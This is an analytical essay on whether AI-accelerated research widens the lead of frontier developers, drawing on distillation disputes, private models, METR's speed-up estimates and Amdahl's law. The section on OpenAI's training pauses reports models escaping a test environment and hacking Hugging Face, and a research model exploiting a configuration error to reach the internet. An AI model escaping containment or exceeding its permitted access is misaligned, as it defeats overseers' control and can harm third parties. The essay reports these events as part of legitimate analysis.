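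The gap would widen less if the leader needed a new training run before it could use its own discoveries. If the leader and its followers each took three months per run, the leader would be roughly one generation of models ahead, and the gap would depend on how much each generation improves. Followers would struggle most to match improvements that need no long run, such as faster code or a better way to organise a team of agents, because the leader could use several of them before anyone outside noticed the first.

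Staff movement may also do less to keep developers close. A researcher who changes jobs takes along years of knowledge about what works and what doesn't. If AI agents run most of the experiments, departing employees will know a smaller share of what the company has learned, and the agents won't leave for a competitor. A rival that stole a copy of the model, though, would have the AI that does the research.

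Unequal computing power is likely to matter more. A developer short of chips can still hire brilliant people, as DeepSeek did. Once AI does the research, a shortage of chips will limit the number of researchers as well as the experiments they can run. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. With the exponent of 0.6 used earlier for parallel research, eight times the labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast.

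DeepSeek can't easily fix this by buying more chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Chinese companies may still get smuggled chips or rent chips abroad. American officials say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that it got in one of those ways.

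In April, Epoch AI said the research advantage from running more AI was noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected it to become so within a few years. The gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. Developers with similar numbers of chips could still speed up together, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might stay close while developers with a tenth as many chips fall behind.

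### Accusations and restrictions in 2026

If distillation helps followers most, leaders have a reason to prevent it. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on access from certain regions. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to pass for an ordinary heavy user. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a congressional committee that Chinese companies were using intermediaries to get around its own restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

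In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. By September it had accused seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). If those exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes MiniMax's did, they would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly 400 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

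The number of answers collected from a model doesn't show how much they improved the model trained on them. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory on 8 September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified its role in Chinese AI as a whole. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. The AI developers making these accusations also compete with the companies they accuse. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation.

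Blocking accounts won't end distillation. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that developers may be able to stop direct campaigns fairly easily, but that a rival can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections for GPT-6.2 Astra, without solving that problem.

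Withholding a model works better, because a rival can't train on answers that nobody outside the company has seen. Suppose a developer uses a new model privately for two months before releasing it, and a rival then needs three months to collect answers and train on them. If the rival relies on distillation, it will be at least five months behind, and each extra month of private use adds a month to the gap.

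The restrictions on the newest models do much less than this. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly to vetted organisations, but TecAdmin points out that it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is on general sale with stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Rivals lose access to some dangerous skills but can still learn from most of what the leaders' models do. They can even rent GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI considers unusually good at AI research. It is the first model that OpenAI has released despite rating it "High" for AI self-improvement, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. As long as companies sell models like this, distillation and ordinary use will both help followers keep up.

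### Whether the training pauses changed the order

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, which is a rough test of how easily a leader can lose its lead. In July, its models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", but later said the pause "did not halt all research".

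The second pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. OpenAI's researchers had to work without their best AI for those 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had cut training off from the internet.

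The two pauses total 25 days, which is about one point of progress at 14 ECI points a year, or about two at the faster rate METR measured at Anthropic. A loss of that size could explain why OpenAI went from two points ahead of Anthropic in September to level in November, but the change could easily be chance, because the scores have errors of several points.

The Artificial Analysis index is no better for detecting a change this small. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that in early September, Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the index fell from five points to two and then to zero within a week. Artificial Analysis had twice revised the tests that make up the index, while the models themselves had not changed.

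The pauses may have affected which developer reached this level of capability first. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI matched it on the ECI eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra. If every day of the pauses delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by a day, OpenAI would otherwise have released it on 23 October, 17 days before Fable 5.2. That is an upper limit on the delay, because some work continued during the pauses. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic kept up its full pace throughout, which it may not have done.

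The biggest change in the ranking that autumn was Google's rise from about five months behind to a brief first place. The pauses had little to do with it, since a rival's 25-day pause could account for less than one of those five months.

OpenAI's new safeguards could eventually delay it more than the pauses did. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that applied to all its research, a sixth of its computing power would go to monitoring, and with the same exponent of 0.6, progress would be about 10% slower. After eight months, OpenAI would have lost as much time as in both pauses combined. A company that adopts such safeguards alone falls behind rivals that don't. thezvi's *AI #197* describes Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier, which sets out what he wants from AI legislation. A law that slowed every American developer equally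 would leave their order unchanged but shorten their lead over developers in other countries.

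## Whether a better private model speeds up its owner's research

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of Sacks's argument to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel said that better AI was supposed to help a company build still better AI, but he saw Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "shifting around the podium every few months". He asked why the company with the best coding model gained no lasting advantage if these models made researchers so productive.

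Amodei replied that the advantage existed but had only just become large enough to notice. He guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work as a whole by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and he expected the speedup to keep snowballing. He also said that several companies had models good enough for coding, and that Anthropic was "not perfectly good" at stopping rivals from using its models.

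The last point matters most for the lead. A developer pulls ahead only if its model helps it more than its rivals' models help them. Suppose two developers start level, and AI makes one's research 20% faster and the other's 15% faster. After a year the first has made 1.20 years of ordinary progress and the second 1.15. At its own pace, the second can catch up in

(1.20 ÷ 1.15 − 1) × 365 days ≈ 16 days

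The difference is about three quarters of an ECI point, far too small for the index to detect. A five-percentage-point difference in speed-up is also plausible between close rivals. On Amodei's figures, the speed-up was rising by about two percentage points a month, so a developer with a 15% speed-up would be using models about ten weeks older than those of a developer with a 20% speed-up.

Amodei's answer can therefore explain why Anthropic hasn't pulled clear of its rivals. Even if Anthropic had been the only company getting any help from AI, a speed-up rising from 5% to about 17% over six months would have gained it only three weeks by the time of the interview. A rival could erase that lead with one well-timed release. But an effect this small wouldn't show up in the rankings, so they can't confirm his estimate, and Amodei was guessing about his own company.

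### Models that only their owners use

The relevant comparison is between the models researchers use at work, which may be months ahead of the ones on sale. Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented case. Anthropic's staff had it by March 2026, when the company asked 130 employees how much it raised their output, The Decoder reports. Selected organisations got it in April, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class on general sale, came out in June, so Anthropic's researchers had such a model at least ten weeks before ordinary customers did.

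The gap in ability was larger than you would guess from the dates. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it roughly five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to everyone afterwards, was only one point above the trend. A customer who judged Anthropic's progress by Opus 4.7 would have underestimated that progress by about four months.

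OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5.5 later in April, so neither figure is a lead over OpenAI. The lag between the two companies' private models that spring could have been a month or two, or nothing.

In the autumn, Anthropic again had stronger models than it had released. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and found three unreleased models. Anthropic finished training one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than anything the public had seen. So when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, it had had a stronger model since July. If Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is one of the three, Anthropic had it for between a couple of weeks and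 four months before anyone else. Some of that time goes on safety testing, so the delay isn't entirely a deliberate choice to hold the model back.

Three months of progress is about seven points at the recent pace of 29 points a year, far more than the gap between the released flagships. Parekh reports that OpenAI also has an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. If two companies each keep their best model private for three months, they look as close as if both had released at once, and neither gains on the other. Developers without a strong model of their own lose out, because they have to use what the leaders sell, which is always at least three months old.

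Developers also get more out of a model than their customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI companies can do more with the same model because they run it with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The figure is rough, and the gap is larger between AI companies and the public than between Anthropic and OpenAI or Google.

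### More code and more research

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the interview Amodei called a similar figure, 90% of lines, "a very weak criterion" and described a series of harder ones. AI might write every line but leave people to set up the machines, test the features and write the memos. Later it might do 90% of those tasks too, and eventually all of them, at which point engineers would move on to managing. Patel noted that compilers, which turn human-readable code into machine instructions, could be said to write all of today's software, but nobody measures productivity that way.

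The amount of code has the same weakness. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in its engineers' code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to The Decoder, it also thinks the fourfold gain that employees reported in the March survey is a bit too high. The company found that Claude's code was somewhat worse than people's in late 2025, so some of the extra code may have fixed problems in the rest.

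Even so, eight times the code is hard to reconcile with a trivial gain in researchers' overall output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output in every standard economic model he tries, assuming a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. This result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. It is also about one researcher's output. A company whose researchers each do twice as much won't make progress twice as fast if they have to wait for the same chips.

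People are poor judges of their own speed with these tools. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on others. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. When Patel raised this trial, Amodei replied that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it sees the results every few months when it launches a model. The trial used tools from early 2025, which are far behind today's, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps now. It is still a good reason to distrust any figure based on employees' own estimates. By October 2026, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were 12 times as productive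 as they would be without AI, twice their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

A more useful measure is the share of research that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which Anthropic says rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This share doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true figure could be higher, because people also get help with the tasks they lead themselves, or lower, if the tasks Claude leads weren't holding up the research.

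Anthropic has also shown agents carrying out an open-ended project by themselves. People gave them an unsolved problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving it. The agents worked for more than 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, so the result is better evidence about the price of research labour than about its quality.

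OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its automated "research intern", which it wants to follow with a full AI researcher by March 2028. The intern is defined by the length and clarity of its tasks, while Claude's share is based on who does most of the work, so we can't tell from these claims which company has automated more.

Neither company claims that AI now runs its research. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times that earlier attempts to have models train and improve other models, including some by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

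### The pace inside Anthropic

These figures all describe inputs to research. Anthropic has also set a threshold for output, which it would reach if AI sped up its work enough to make two years of progress in one. It plans to have tighter security and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place before it reaches that threshold. In August it reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2".

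That finding did not last long. In November METR estimated the acceleration in Anthropic's scores since October 2025 at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Rodriguez writes that METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers. She adds that the company said in a later version of its prospectus that it had crossed the line, based on its current pace and what it expects of its next models.

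Estimates of the speed-up have risen as they have included more private models. In September, the Opus 5.5 technical report estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The Claude Haiku 5.5 report estimated 1.7 times, and METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Thezvi thinks the internal models rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump with the same pace before and after it, though he concedes that one could argue this from public models alone.

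Toby Ord thinks the jump still explains a good deal. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that, he reads the same scores as progress about 1.4 times as fast. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but that doesn't rule out his explanation, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in jumps, and a line fitted across a jump will look too steep. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left uncensored, and never the main part.

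That reply is hard to assess for the same reason. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, Anthropic's lead is partly knowledge of how to use AI in research, which could spread to rivals. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

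METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration in autumn 2026 to AI, but the scores began to climb faster in October 2025. Four months later, Amodei put AI's contribution at 15–20%. If the pace had already nearly doubled by then, AI accounted for only about a fifth of the extra speed. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. So something else must have started the acceleration, with AI taking over later. Progress has also sped up for other reasons before, as Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four industry-wide measures of capability and traced it to the arrival of reasoning models.

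METR says the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. Its index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But an index can also miss progress. Mathematics scores are rising hardly any faster than before, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong.

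### Whether the leaders have moved apart

If Anthropic's research has nearly doubled in speed, mainly because of its own AI, Patel's question is harder to answer than it was in February. In a year at that speed, Anthropic would gain almost eleven months of ordinary progress on a rival still working at the old speed. If the two had started level, Anthropic would lead by about 13 ECI points, but its best public model is tied with OpenAI's.

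Part of the explanation is that Anthropic started behind OpenAI. Opus 4.5 reached GPT-5's score of 150 in late November 2025, three and a half months after GPT-5 came out. A year later Fable 5.2 reached 174, eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra did. Between those two scores, Anthropic gained about 25 points a year and OpenAI about 19. Each rate could be off by several points, because the scores are uncertain at both ends and Epoch AI revises them. But Anthropic's faster gain fits METR's remark that the company's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the acceleration against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

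OpenAI also seems to have sped up, since its 19 points a year is faster than the industry's usual 14 or 15. This is what one would expect if AI helps both companies about equally. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimates that research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by the time of writing. This is one writer's estimate, and engineering is only part of research. The 1.4 figure is compatible with Amodei's 15–20% if engineering makes up about half the work, since speeding up half of it by 1.4 times makes the whole about 17% faster.

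Small differences in private models would still not show up in the scores. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold pace, it made Anthropic's research about 72% faster in October 2026, up from about 17% in February. That is a rise of nearly seven percentage points a month. A rival whose models ran ten weeks behind would then be about 56% faster than without AI, and over a year Anthropic would gain

(1.72 ÷ 1.56 − 1) × 365 days ≈ 37 days

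on it, or about two and a half ECI points. In February the same ten-week delay was worth 16 days a year. The snowball may well be rolling, but at this size the error in the scores can hide it, and so can a rival's larger training run or a month's difference in release dates.

The index could also miss a lead in a narrow ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, such as finding ways to make training cheaper, from the broad ability that most customers pay for. A private model might be far ahead in narrow ability but level in broad ability. The evidence for this is thin, though in Lee's September scores, Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in software engineering while trailing it overall.

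So far, gaps at the top have not widened as automation has risen. But if both companies kept up their rates of 25 and 19 points a year for another year, Anthropic would be about six points ahead. This prediction can be tested, because a gap of that size is just large enough to detect on the ECI. If the companies remain tied while Claude leads half of Anthropic's research, the case that a better model helps its owner pull further ahead will be much weaker.

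Anthropic's plans suggest that it doesn't think its current lead is safe. As thezvi reads its prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop") the core of its business plan and says it will lose to its rivals without it. A company whose lead was already secure would have no reason to write that, although a prospectus has to emphasize risks.

### What limits the benefit

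When Patel pressed him, Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a job. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)

The law explains how a much better private model can make little difference to its owner. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of 12 times with their best internal model and half that with Mythos 5. Both numbers are surely too high for research as a whole, but suppose they were right for the part of the work that AI can speed up, and that a rival had nothing better than Mythos 5:

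| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall pace with the 12× model | Overall pace with the 6× model | Lead gained in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.85× | 1.71× | 4 weeks |
| 70% | 2.79× | 2.40× | 2 months |
| 90% | 5.71× | 4.00× | 5 months |
| 100% | 12× | 6× | 12 months |

The private model is twice as useful as the rival's in every row, yet at 50% it gains its owner only four weeks, mostly because the model's half of the work gets done sooner but the research still has to wait for the other half. As the model's share of the work rises, the same twofold advantage saves far more time. Developers could therefore stay close while most of research is being automated and move apart near the end, even if the leader's model never suddenly improves.

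The share depends partly on work that has little to do with computers. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, which an AI may be unable to do for some time. It also warns against guessing which jobs will last, because designing new algorithms seemed like one of the safer ones until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve started doing it.

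Computing power for experiments is the more serious limit. An AI that writes the code for an experiment in a minute doesn't make the experiment run any faster, and the AI itself uses chips that could have run another experiment.

A better model might get round this by choosing its experiments well. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company was finding very promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see what works. Trying ten ideas instead of one is real progress if each can be tested on a small model with little computing power. But it also uses up to ten times the computing power, and some ideas can only be shown to work at a scale where nobody has enough for ten attempts.

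METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, and computing power for both experiments and training, and saw no evidence of any that would bind in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, and its view of the limits changed several times during the eleven weeks as it got more detailed information. Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version. If no limit binds in those 12 months, the share in the table could keep rising.

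If experiments do become the limit on research, the lead will depend on who has more chips. Two developers with the same number of chips would run about the same number of experiments, so neither would get far ahead, even if one had a much better private model. The exception would be if that model were also better at identifying which experiments to skip.
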